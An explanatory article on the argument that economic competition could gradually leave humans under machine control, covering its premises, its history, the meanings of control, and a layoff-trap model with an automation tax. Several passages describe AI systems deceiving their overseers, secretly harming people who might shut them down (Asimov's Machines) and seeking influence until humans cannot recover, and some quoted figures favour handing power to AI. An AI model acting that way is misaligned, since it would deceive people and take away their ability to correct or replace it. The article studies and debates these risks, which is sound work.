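# Economic competition and the risk that humans come under the control of superintelligent machines

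## The argument and where it came from

A number of computer scientists and economists argue that ordinary economic competition could end with machines in control of human affairs. In their account, firms replace workers with artificial intelligence (AI) because their rivals do, investors favour the firms that replace the most, and governments go along for fear of falling behind other governments. Each replacement looks sensible to whoever makes it. But people have influence over firms and governments partly because firms and governments need them, and each replacement reduces that need a little. Nobody plans the resulting loss of influence, and it requires no machine rebellion or coordinated seizure of power. The process is now usually called gradual disempowerment, after the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues.

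CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, illustrates the first step with a hammer factory. The owner has known his workers for years and does not want to fire them. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster, along with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to run the office. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and do not care who made it, so the owner has to automate too or close. The example shows why a single firm cannot hold out against automation, but it takes further premises to conclude that the owner would lose control of his automated factory, or that the workers he fired would lose their votes along with their wages.

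### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has six:

1. **Competition rewards building and deploying machines that replace people.** A firm or state that holds back loses ground to one that does not, so even those who would rather hold back go along.
2. **Human work becomes marginal to production.** Machines do nearly all of it better or more cheaply than people can.
3. **Decisions follow the work.** People hand machines the choices as well as the tasks, because a human who checks every choice slows everything down.
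4. **Neither ownership nor the state preserves human control.** Shareholders hold title to firms whose workings they cannot follow, and governments have less reason to heed citizens whose work, taxes and military service they can do without.
5. **Enhancing humans does not restore it.** Implants or genetic changes fail to keep pace with the machines, or they help a few people and leave behind the unenhanced, meaning everyone whose mind and body no such technology has augmented.
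6. **The result lasts and is bad.** Humans cannot undo it, and they would not have chosen it.

Rejecting the argument for machine rule still leaves other serious prospects, which depend on the step rejected. A person who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third should expect mass unemployment in a world that humans still run. Someone who accepts the first three, but thinks owners can keep control of their machines, should worry about a few very powerful humans.

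*Superintelligence* means a machine, or a population of machines, that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A very large number of cheap, competent systems would support premise 2 just as well as a single, far more intelligent one.

The *labour share* is the part of national income that pays for human work; the rest goes to the owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent in the United States, where it has been stable for over a century, and they put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of American output. People therefore both make and buy most of what the economy produces. Premise 2 implies that the labour share falls towards zero. Pay could still rise for a time, since 5 per cent of an economy twelve times as large equals 60 per cent of today's.

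*Compute* is the computing resources that developers use to train and run AI systems. To add another copy of an AI system, a firm needs only the compute to run it, whereas another human expert takes years of upbringing and schooling.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system does what a particular person or organization wants. A system that serves a company's managers perfectly may serve its customers badly, so the word means little unless one specifies whose wants are meant. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to whole economies and states. They call an economy or state aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want.

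### Slow loss and sudden takeover

In the better-known story about dangerous AI, humans lose control faster. A system acquires goals its makers did not intend, conceals them, gains a decisive advantage and takes power almost at once. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* sets out a version with four premises: by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity; incentives and coordination failures mean someone will build it; aligning it with its designers' goals is hard and many parties will try, so some of it will be misaligned; and disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals.

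The second of these closely resembles premise 1 above. The two arguments differ on the third, which the slow one does not need. Kulveit and colleagues accept that each AI system may do exactly what its operator asks, but they still expect people to lose influence, because what operators ask for depends on the competition they face. If that is right, better methods for aligning AI with its operators would prevent a sudden loss of control but not a slow one. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that measures the abilities of robots, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". Whether the danger remains when machines are obedient is among the most disputed points in the debate.

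The two routes are also compatible. A hostile system or a human plotter could seize much more in a society that has automated its army and civil service.

### From Butler to Kulveit

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as the dominant one on earth. He answered that people were making their own successors by adding daily to the power of machines and to their ability to regulate themselves. Humans, he wrote, would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought humans might live better that way than in their present "wild state".

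Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would go on needing people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones, so the interests of the two races would be inseparable. He also saw that this might fail, because machines already helped to make machines and people had every interest in taking that further. His reassurance holds only while machines depend on people, and the modern argument starts from the point at which that dependence ends. Butler's letter closed by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine (with how much irony is hard to tell) and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. People's ability to give up the machines if they wanted to is still a fair test of whether a loss of control is permanent.

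Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, gave a version of the argument without this dependence. In his version, robots compete with people for economic resources and win, until people cannot afford enough food, water, land or energy. *Joy to the World*, a commentary on the debate, reports that he compared the robots to the placental mammals that wiped out competing marsupials in the Americas. A press article on the site of IATP, an American policy institute, names his book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* among the works that had recently raised such possibilities. In Moravec's scenario, robot industries outbid people for what they need, so no one has to take anything by force. This assumes that the robots' earnings go to the robots, or to firms that spend them on more robots. If the earnings went to human owners, those owners could bid too, which is why so much later argument is about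 ownership.

Moravec's scenario reached a wide public through the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference where both spoke. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described a near-utopia of humans merged with robotic technology. Joy was most troubled by a passage in it headed "The New Luddite Challenge", written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, and he reproduced it in his essay for Wired magazine. Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than humans can, and that machines therefore do all the work. He then described a drift into dependence, in which the machines serve people so well that people can no longer manage without them. These people may be perfectly comfortable,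 unlike the humans in Moravec's scenario, who lose out on price. Kaczynski's scenario is an early form of premise 3.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a mechanism for this drift. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described two kinds of failure other than a malicious AI catching its creators by surprise. The first, "going out with a whimper", arises because some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error on a massive scale can cut the number of reported crimes or raise an investor's wealth on paper, but it is much worse at preventing crime or giving the investor effective control over resources. As institutions rely on such methods, the measured targets diverge from the real ones. People notice and adjust the targets for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to do this unaided. Investors still own shares in increasingly profitable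 companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but the advisers around them manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. A state that tries to slow this process falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubted there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong.

His second failure, the "bang", involves AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They make themselves useful while that is the best way to gain influence, and stop once humans could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

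Carl Shulman, another researcher on the subject, objected in the comments that this account obscured the outcome, since machines that control a society also control its armies. Christiano granted that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. He added that the slow phase could be brief, with the robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later, and that he had described it at length because it contained the last chance to act. Shulman also doubted that the in-between condition was stable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. If he is right, the gradual phase is short and leads to one of two very different outcomes, and the picture of humanity declining slowly over generations is misleading.

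Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend. Kulveit and colleagues dropped that condition. Their case rests on six claims:

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate human acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and thought.
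3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. Money buys policy, for instance, and the policy then brings in more money.
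6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may in the end be unable to keep themselves alive. The authors call this an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which reverses Butler's point about dependence. It holds that people are protected from their own institutions because the institutions cannot run without them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." The claim is hard to test because nobody has observed what happens when this protection disappears. The paper says the protection is easy to overlook for the same reason, since "we have never seen its absence". Its closest real example is the rentier state, which lives on income from resources such as oil and so depends little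 on its citizens' work and taxes, although humans still staff its ministries and police.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans stay well off but have less and less control, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure even basic needs. They acknowledge drawing on earlier work. In 2018, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered how AI workers might multiply until people could not afford necessities, which is the mechanism Moravec had described. In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because it is quicker, until neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

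### Who takes it seriously, and what their numbers measure

Butler expected machines to become supreme after a "course of ages". Recent authors think in decades or less, largely because of what AI systems can already do. CBS News lists frontier mathematics, hard science, programming, writing, art and music among the fields in which AI increasingly excels, and reports that models may soon be better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The same forecast for physical work, such as packing boxes or building houses, depends on further advances in robotics. Premise 2 therefore looks closer to being true for desk jobs than for physical ones, though even in desk jobs a machine that does every listed task well has not yet replaced the person who decides which tasks need doing.

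The probability most often cited alongside the argument comes from Duvenaud, a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that tested the alignment of its models. In August 2025 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By doom he meant a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed by any route, including sudden takeover as well as slow decline. He considered a mixture of those two most likely, in which gradual disempowerment gets partway before alignment fails or something seizes power much faster.

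Wiblin then asked how far the estimate would fall if Duvenaud thought well of a future full of intelligent beings doing things he does not currently find beautiful. Duvenaud replied that it would fall to 5 or 10 per cent. Most of his estimate therefore depends on a judgement about the worth of whatever wins an unrestrained competition, and someone who shared all his expectations about economics and politics could still give a far lower figure. Duvenaud described his analysis as amateur and said he hoped it would provoke historians, sociologists and economists into doing better.

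Kulveit and colleagues quote an estimate by Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people in every area) in a way that ends in extinction. He placed four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the decade after. His estimate covers the slow route but counts only extinction, so it excludes a future in which humans live comfortably without power. Christiano, whose scenario did much to make the slow route familiar, wrote in 2019 that in his median outcome people avoid catastrophe. All three estimates are personal judgements by people who chose to work on the problem, and averaging them would be a mistake.

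Economists have given their most visible support to a much weaker claim. On 13 July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab released *We Must Act Now* (2026), a four-sentence statement organised by Korinek with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, and within days Axios counted nearly 2,000 names in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and they call for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

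That is a warning of economic disruption. It gives some support to premise 2, at least as something to prepare for, but it does not mention machines taking decisions away from humans, and signing it does not imply agreement with premises 3 to 6. Some signatories went further in their own statements. Agrawal raised the possibility that AI severely concentrates wealth, which is a fear about a few humans rather than machines. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio came closer to premise 1. In ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), he urged collective, democratic choices instead of "letting market forces play out".

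The sharpest public objection came from John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who found it absurd that policymakers should act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He wrote that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Axios reported that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT and one of the signatories, answered that the industry's present focus on AGI already amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that a change of direction must come first. His answer assumes that somebody can steer the technology. Premise 1 casts doubt on that assumption, since a firm or country that changes direction alone may only lose its place to a rival.

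## What it means for humans to be controlled by machines

Writers use "disempowerment" and "loss of control" for several different conditions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. At least four conditions need separating. People may be economically unneeded, meaning nobody would pay for their work. They may be poor. They may lack influence, so their wishes make little difference to how the world develops. And they may be ruled, so someone or something else makes the final decisions about how they live.

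Each of these can occur without the other three. Nobody needs the work of a retired landlady, but she may have a vote and a good enough income to back a political campaign. Farm labourers in a poor democracy own very little, yet the country depends on their harvest and their votes decide who governs it. The citizens of a small, rich country whose exports are in high demand run their own affairs and live well, but have almost no effect on world history. The chief minister of an absolute king is rich, indispensable and influential, but the king can have him executed at any time.

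The argument from competition begins with people becoming unneeded and ends with their subordination. Subordination is a lasting condition in which machines make the decisions that shape human lives and humans cannot overrule or replace the machines. The landlady, who is unneeded but comfortable, shows that being unneeded does not by itself lead to subordination.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

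Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment partly by how well people live. Under relative disempowerment, people who earn little or nothing from work might still live well on dividends, government payments or a universal basic income, and rapid growth would hide their loss of influence. Eventually, almost all economic activity might consist of machines building computing infrastructure and running calculations for purposes that mean nothing to humans.

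Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, described a similar future in a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*. Humans in that future receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but still have a high standard of living. To take invented figures, if world output grew a thousandfold while the human share of income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, people as a whole would have ten times their present income but no say over 99 per cent of the spending.

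Kulveit and colleagues find a partial parallel in the Indigenous cultures of North America. Modern tools and digital media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but their cultures remain marginal within the surrounding states.

In the absolute case, people go without necessities in an economy that looks rich. Machines might outbid them, as in Moravec's scenario. Or producers might stop serving customers who account for a tiny share of spending, and the supply chains that keep people alive would decay. Anything that mostly takes computation could stay cheap, so a person might have endless entertainment in virtual worlds but be unable to afford food. The paper also includes in this category the loss of any part in economic decisions, and compares people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm. The comparison fits the category badly,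 because cattle have food and shelter but no influence over the farm.

Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. A person with ten times today's income can buy ten times as many manufactured goods, but not ten times as much land if other bidders control 99 per cent of the money. The outcome then depends largely on whether the law keeps some land, water and energy out of the bidding.

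### Three tests of control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, losing control of an AI system differs from losing control of what people want from the world, such as a dependable supply of food. People could lose their food supply because software failed and disrupted it, without any machine gaining control of anything. Subordination is narrower, because in that condition the machines do make the decisions. For any function that a machine performs, such as setting interest rates or allocating hospital beds, three questions help to detect it:

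1. Would the outcome change if most humans wanted it to?
2. Could humans take the function back and perform it themselves?
3. Could they replace the machine with a different one?

Humans are subordinate to a machine only if they cannot overrule it, replace it with people or replace it with another machine, and this situation lasts. A hospital that could never go back to paper records, but could change its software supplier, depends on machines without being subordinate to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because humans may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

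The question about what most humans want has two weaknesses as a test of control. First, a machine might do everything the majority wants but remain free to stop. Humans are in control only if they can change the outcome even when the machine disapproves. Second, a machine might shape what people want, so that its decisions would never visibly conflict with their wishes.

A constitutional monarch has formal authority but little control. The monarch signs every law and formally appoints the government, but cannot change a law at will, take over the work of ministers or choose different ones. Voters under the same constitution can change the laws and the government. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If machines still required human signatures, humans might be in the monarch's position, with formal authority over decisions they no longer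 made.

A pensioner who hands her savings to a fund manager may not understand any of his trades, but she keeps control because she can give him new instructions, move the money to a rival or put it in a savings account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, holds that deference is not in itself a sign of disempowerment or a problem, but becomes a problem if, for example, it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality. If the manager sent the pensioner false statements, she would keep all her legal rights but see no reason to use them, much like the deceived investors in Christiano's scenario. Replacing the human manager with a machine makes no difference in principle, provided she can check its results and other managers use different systems. If they all used the same system, her right to switch would be of little use.

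In Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, a fast-food restaurant installs software that directs its minimum-wage workers through headsets. Other employers adopt it, and mass unemployment follows. The unemployed end up in cheap government housing, where they have food and safety but little hope of leaving, and medicine in the water keeps them from having children. The restaurant's owners can change the software's instructions, do the manager's job or choose other software, but the workers cannot. A wealthy few rule the country. Although workers obey a machine all day, the novel therefore depicts power concentration, in which a few humans hold most economic and political power. Machines are not necessarily in control when most humans cannot change an outcome, because a few humans may still be able to.

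A well-kept dog cannot overrule its owner, run the household or choose another one. It has some influence, since it can often get a walk by whining, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. The dog is better off than the cattle because its owner wants it to be happy, and a human in its place would be comfortable but completely subordinate.

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is harder to judge. Supercomputers called the Machines manage the economy of a peaceful and prosperous Earth. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, learns of small economic errors that have hurt members of an anti-Machine movement. Susan Calvin works out that the Machines made the errors on purpose. They had concluded that humanity's peace depended on them, so they slightly harmed people who might have removed them, and hid it to avoid anger and resistance.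 People in this world probably get what they want on most matters, because the Machines aim at human good. But people cannot take the economy back or build something else to run it. A human still holds the highest office, but may not know that humans have lost this control.

### Whether humanity ever had control

Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that humanity never fully controlled its future, because environmental and economic forces had always determined it. Critics of the argument about AI make a similar point. Chin and colleagues report the bluntest version of it, that people cannot lose control they never had.

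This is a good objection to any strong idea of present control. Suppose most citizens of a liberal democracy want a company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model. They might not get their way, because the company has legal protections and the state has procedures to follow. Even a very large majority might fail, and would certainly not succeed quickly. Companies and rich individuals already frustrate majorities, mostly without help from AI.

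The usual reply is that large majorities can still change the law if they care enough. A supermajority of Americans could elect enough members of Congress to pass a statute, and with two thirds of both houses, to override a president's veto. When majorities fail, it is often because other humans with more power block them, in which case power is divided unequally among humans but humanity as a whole still holds it.

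This reply gives little comfort to anyone outside the powerful group. It also assumes that elected officials broadly share their voters' wishes, which they often do not. And if a few people already hold most of the power, machines might displace those few more easily than they could displace everyone. The objection therefore refutes the claim that AI would end an age of human self-government, but subordination to machines would still differ from the present. The people who frustrate a majority today grow old, change their minds and need others to work for them. Under subordination, no group of humans could change the outcome, however large or powerful it was.

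### Whether machines gain power at human expense

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) shows that humans do not necessarily lose power when machines gain it, because "power" has two meanings. It can mean power over someone, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, or power to do things, which is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and so able to do much more, while her patients gain years in which to do things themselves. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. These resources give machines power to do things, and a gain in that kind of power does not by itself mean a loss for humans.

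Even power over people does not always disempower them. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and assigns positions with the team's consent and for the players' benefit. He therefore looks at three narrower kinds of loss. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* takes away people's means of building good lives, including food, shelter, friendships and meaningful activity. *Disenfranchisement* removes humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. One of these losses can occur without the others. If humans governed a flourishing Earth while machines controlled the rest of the Milky Way, humanity would be disenfranchised on the largest scale but might be neither dominated nor incapacitated.

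Bales traces two main routes from machine power to these outcomes. In one, machines take control of people to use their labour or stop them interfering. The machines must be in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control humans but weak enough that human work is still useful to them or human resistance still threatens them. The case is also simplest if machines would gain more from force than from trade. Bales doubts that they would, because even the winner of a war suffers losses, and humans might fight back with their own AI systems or ally with some machines against others.

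On the other route, machines acquire resources that people need. They might do this even if humans had nothing to offer and posed no threat. The scope of the machines' goals matters most here. A system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or when, can always use more.

Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is likely only under very strong assumptions, above all that machines will be far more capable than humans and will pursue goals without limit. He calls the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and considers the question unsettled.

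Bales writes about a takeover in which machines actively seize power, so his doubts apply less directly to a gradual loss of control. He mentions in passing that many systems with modest needs could together deprive humans of resources, much as locusts strip a field, but he leaves such combined effects for separate study. His point about trade also applies to gradual loss, since trade protects people while they have something to sell. If human work becomes marginal, as premise 2 holds, people are left with their property, and their safety depends on whether they can keep it. Given Bales's distinction, defenders of the gradual argument have to explain how humans lose influence as machines gain it. Kulveit and colleagues try to do this by saying that institutions listen to people because they need them.

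### Whether comfortable subordination would be bad

One objection is that people ruled by machines would be unfree even if they lived as well as the dog does. Bales takes an account of domination from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, on which being able to control others illegitimately is enough to dominate them, even without ever doing so. Bales notes that Sparrow has applied this idea to AI in a paper whose title states its conclusion, *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*.

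Barnett answers that the rest of society could already kill or rob any individual with little effort, but most people do not live in fear of it because the law protects them. Laws might protect humans from more powerful machines in the same way. One weakness in this comparison is that citizens have some part in making and enforcing the laws that protect them, and those who enforce the laws have to live under them too. Chimpanzees had no part in human law and could not have used a legal agreement to keep humans out of their forests.

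Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would lose enormous potential even if nobody's quality of life fell, because it could no longer direct resources to its own ends. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise count a permanent loss of influence over civilisation among the worst outcomes, even if people survive and prosper. How bad the loss is depends on what the machines do with the resources and on whether a good future has to be a vast one. For example, someone who would be content with a flourishing Earth would lose little if machines took the other planets.

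Some people would accept a ruler if it governed well enough. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the cosmologist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures. In one, a "benevolent dictator" works for the good of humanity, manages its resources and keeps the peace, but people lose much of their freedom. In another, a "protector god" leaves people to run their own affairs except when it steps in to prevent disasters. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) rejects the case for such a ruler on the grounds that people should not abdicate their responsibilities. It nonetheless presents sympathetically the argument that, because humans have built a world of plenty for some and suffering for many, it might seem selfish to stand in the way of something wiser.

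A ruler that humans cannot dismiss has to be benevolent from the start and stay that way, because nobody could correct a mistake. A defender of such a ruler might say that the power to dismiss it is the greater danger, since a reckless majority or a small group of plotters could use that power and bring back war. Asimov's Machines reason in roughly this way, and it leads them to harm their opponents in secret.

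Others accept that machines may inherit the world. In his comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett called a future in which humans have little influence but high living standards OK, and more or less the default. He objects to machines taking power by force, but thinks that if humans willingly hand it over through legal and economic processes, the result is likely to be morally good or at least neutral. He thinks AI systems may have interests that matter morally, and that people should let them pursue their own goals, as they let their children do. He compares humans to the aristocrats who lost their standing in the Industrial Revolution but did not necessarily become worse off. He also expects automation to create so much wealth that dividends, welfare, family support and a few jobs in which customers prefer a human would keep everyone comfortable.

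Critics doubt that the comfort would last. If machines managed capital better than humans did, they would gradually come to own nearly all of it, and they could legally buy up farmland or water. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the debate, says humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of real resources. Barnett agrees that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, so on this point he and his critics disagree mainly about what would happen.

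The comparison with children also raises the moral question of whether machines should have most of the influence. Bales grants that this might be just if machines had moral status and vastly outnumbered humans. But he adds that this does not mean people deciding whether to create such machines should see that result as desirable.

*Eigenism* (2026) describes how a utilitarian could come to favour replacing humans with machines. If the resources that support one human could support many contented digital minds, then maximising total welfare seems to require the exchange. The paper compares this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, using the example of a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. To avoid this outcome, it gives the most moral weight to individuals who contribute something irreplaceable to the community, which counts against creating vast numbers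 of interchangeable copies. But if machines can do everything that people do, this measure might not favour people either.

Succession has supporters among people who work in AI. According to Vox's article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that AI could remain a tool. Faggella called Carson brave and said the room was probably the only one in the country where most people disagreed with him.

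The best-known defender of a similar view is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole and that there is no consensus on how to run the world. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable, though it could go well or badly. His claim that the most intelligent things will gain power is the most doubtful, since the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent.

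Sutton encouraged people to welcome the change. He said that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, and that they can choose whether to regard AI systems as humanity's offspring. Patel agreed that the change was inevitable, but the idea of kinship with AI did not reassure him. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would gladly hand the future to them. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed. Patel thought people should try to give AI systems good values, as parents do with children, without planning their lives for them.

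Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. Barnett likewise approves of handing power to machines only if humans do so willingly. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The owner of a hammer factory who automates because a rival has done so acts voluntarily, and so do the customers who buy the cheaper hammer, but none of them has agreed to let machines run the world.

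## Why competitors build and deploy machines that none would choose together

A rival's robots forced the hammer factory's owner to automate, but the rival may have bought them because it feared competition from him. Economists call this a collective action problem. Each party acts sensibly given what the others may do, but together they reach a result that all of them would have preferred to avoid. Premise 1 is that competition rewards firms for replacing people, and that firms go along even when they would rather hold back. The first part is easy to believe, but the second needs an argument, because an owner who makes money from robots may not want to hold back.

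### The layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, use a model of a single industry to try to supply the argument. Several identical firms simultaneously decide what share of their tasks to give to AI. A machine does a task as well as a worker and costs less, but each further task is harder to automate. Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products, while owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on them. Fired workers recover only part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits, and wages stay fixed. Every firm knows all of this, so none acts out of ignorance.

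A firm that fires a worker keeps all the savings on her wages. She then buys less, and every firm in the industry shares the lost sales. Economists call a cost imposed on others an externality.

Suppose that ten firms share a market equally and that automating involves no expense beyond the machines. A worker costs 15 and the machine that replaces her costs 5, so a firm saves 10 by replacing her. She spent 12 of her 15 on the industry's products, and she finds no other income after losing her job. If only one firm replaces a worker, it saves 10 and loses a tenth of her spending (1.2), so its profit rises by 8.8. If all ten firms do the same, each firm's profit falls by 2, because it saves 10 but loses 12, a tenth of what the ten workers used to spend.

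| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its worker** | 0 | −10.8 |
| **This firm replaces its worker** | +8.8 | −2 |

Replacing the worker leaves a firm better off by 8.8 in either column, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. This holds even if the firm knows exactly where the layoffs will lead, or trusts its nine rivals completely to keep their workers.

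In general, let s be the saving per automated task, ℓ the spending lost per automated task and N the number of firms. Before installation costs, a firm gains s − ℓ/N by automating a task, while the industry as a whole gains s − ℓ. If the cost of installing AI for each additional task rises at a constant rate k as a firm automates more, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas the owners' joint profit would be highest at (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss of spending, and grows with the number of competitors. The model therefore predicts the most excessive automation in crowded industries of small firms, not in those that a technology giant dominates.

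Better machines make the difference larger. If a machine also produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm that automates ahead of its rivals can take customers from them. All the firms try this, and their market shares end up where they started.

If firms automate more than is best for their owners as a group, the owners lose in the sense that they earn less than they would have if all the firms had held back. Whether they also earn less than they did before AI depends on the figures. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use an example in which a machine costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and fired workers recover 30 per cent of the income they lost. With a very large number of firms, the industry then automates twice as much as would be best for its owners. Putting the same figures into the profit formula shows that, if automation stops short of every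 task, competition uses up the entire gain and the owners earn exactly what they earned before anyone automated.

The ten firms are worse off than before only because their machines are fairly expensive. A fired worker cannot take more spending out of the market than she earned, so once a machine costs almost nothing, the saving is at least as large as the lost spending. If such machines are also easy to install, owners acting together would choose to automate everything, and only the workers would want restraint. The argument about machine rule concerns very cheap and capable machines, so the claim that nobody would choose the outcome together holds only if "together" includes the people who lose their jobs.

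### The case for an automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider six remedies and ask whether each one changes what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A universal basic income does not, because it goes to people with and without jobs alike. It raises sales whatever a firm does, so the 8.8 stays the same. It may even attract new firms into the industry, which makes the excess worse. A tax on profits takes the same percentage of whatever a firm earns, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

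Retraining helps because a worker who finds another job keeps spending. If retrained workers earned more than before, the externality would change sign, and firms would automate too little. But in the past, displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of income. Giving workers shares in their firms also helps somewhat, since it returns part of the profit to people who spend it, but a firm gains nothing by offering shares voluntarily.

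Firms might also agree to limit automation. In the example, an agreement among eight of the ten would not be worth keeping, because each worker replaced would save the eight 10 and cost them only 9.6 in lost sales. Nine firms would gain jointly from restraint, but each would still do better by cheating, and rivals cannot easily see how much work a firm has automated.

The remaining option is a tax on each automated task, equal to the damage it does to other firms, which is 10.8 in the example. Replacing a worker would then save a firm 10 but lose it 1.2 in sales and 10.8 in tax. The firm would be 2 worse off, so it keeps the worker. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the damage and, over time, the tax.

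The conclusion that only this tax corrects the problem holds only for the six remedies and this one externality. A legal limit on automation could also change firms' choices, if a government knew where to set it. The tax requires an authority that can observe what firms automate and make them all pay. If one country imposes it alone, automation may move abroad, so the paper suggests border charges like those some propose for carbon. The same problem then arises among countries, which have no authority above them to levy the tax.

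Agreements look more promising in a rival model. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, start from the fact that a law office can pay for AI per request and stop when it has no orders, but must pay a team of lawyers every month. They also assume that a firm with a human team earns more from each extra customer, because people can tailor the work, check it and take responsibility for it. Keeping a team therefore pays only in a large market. If most firms keep their staff, wages keep the market large and each firm does better by keeping its own, but if most automate, the market shrinks and each does better by automating.

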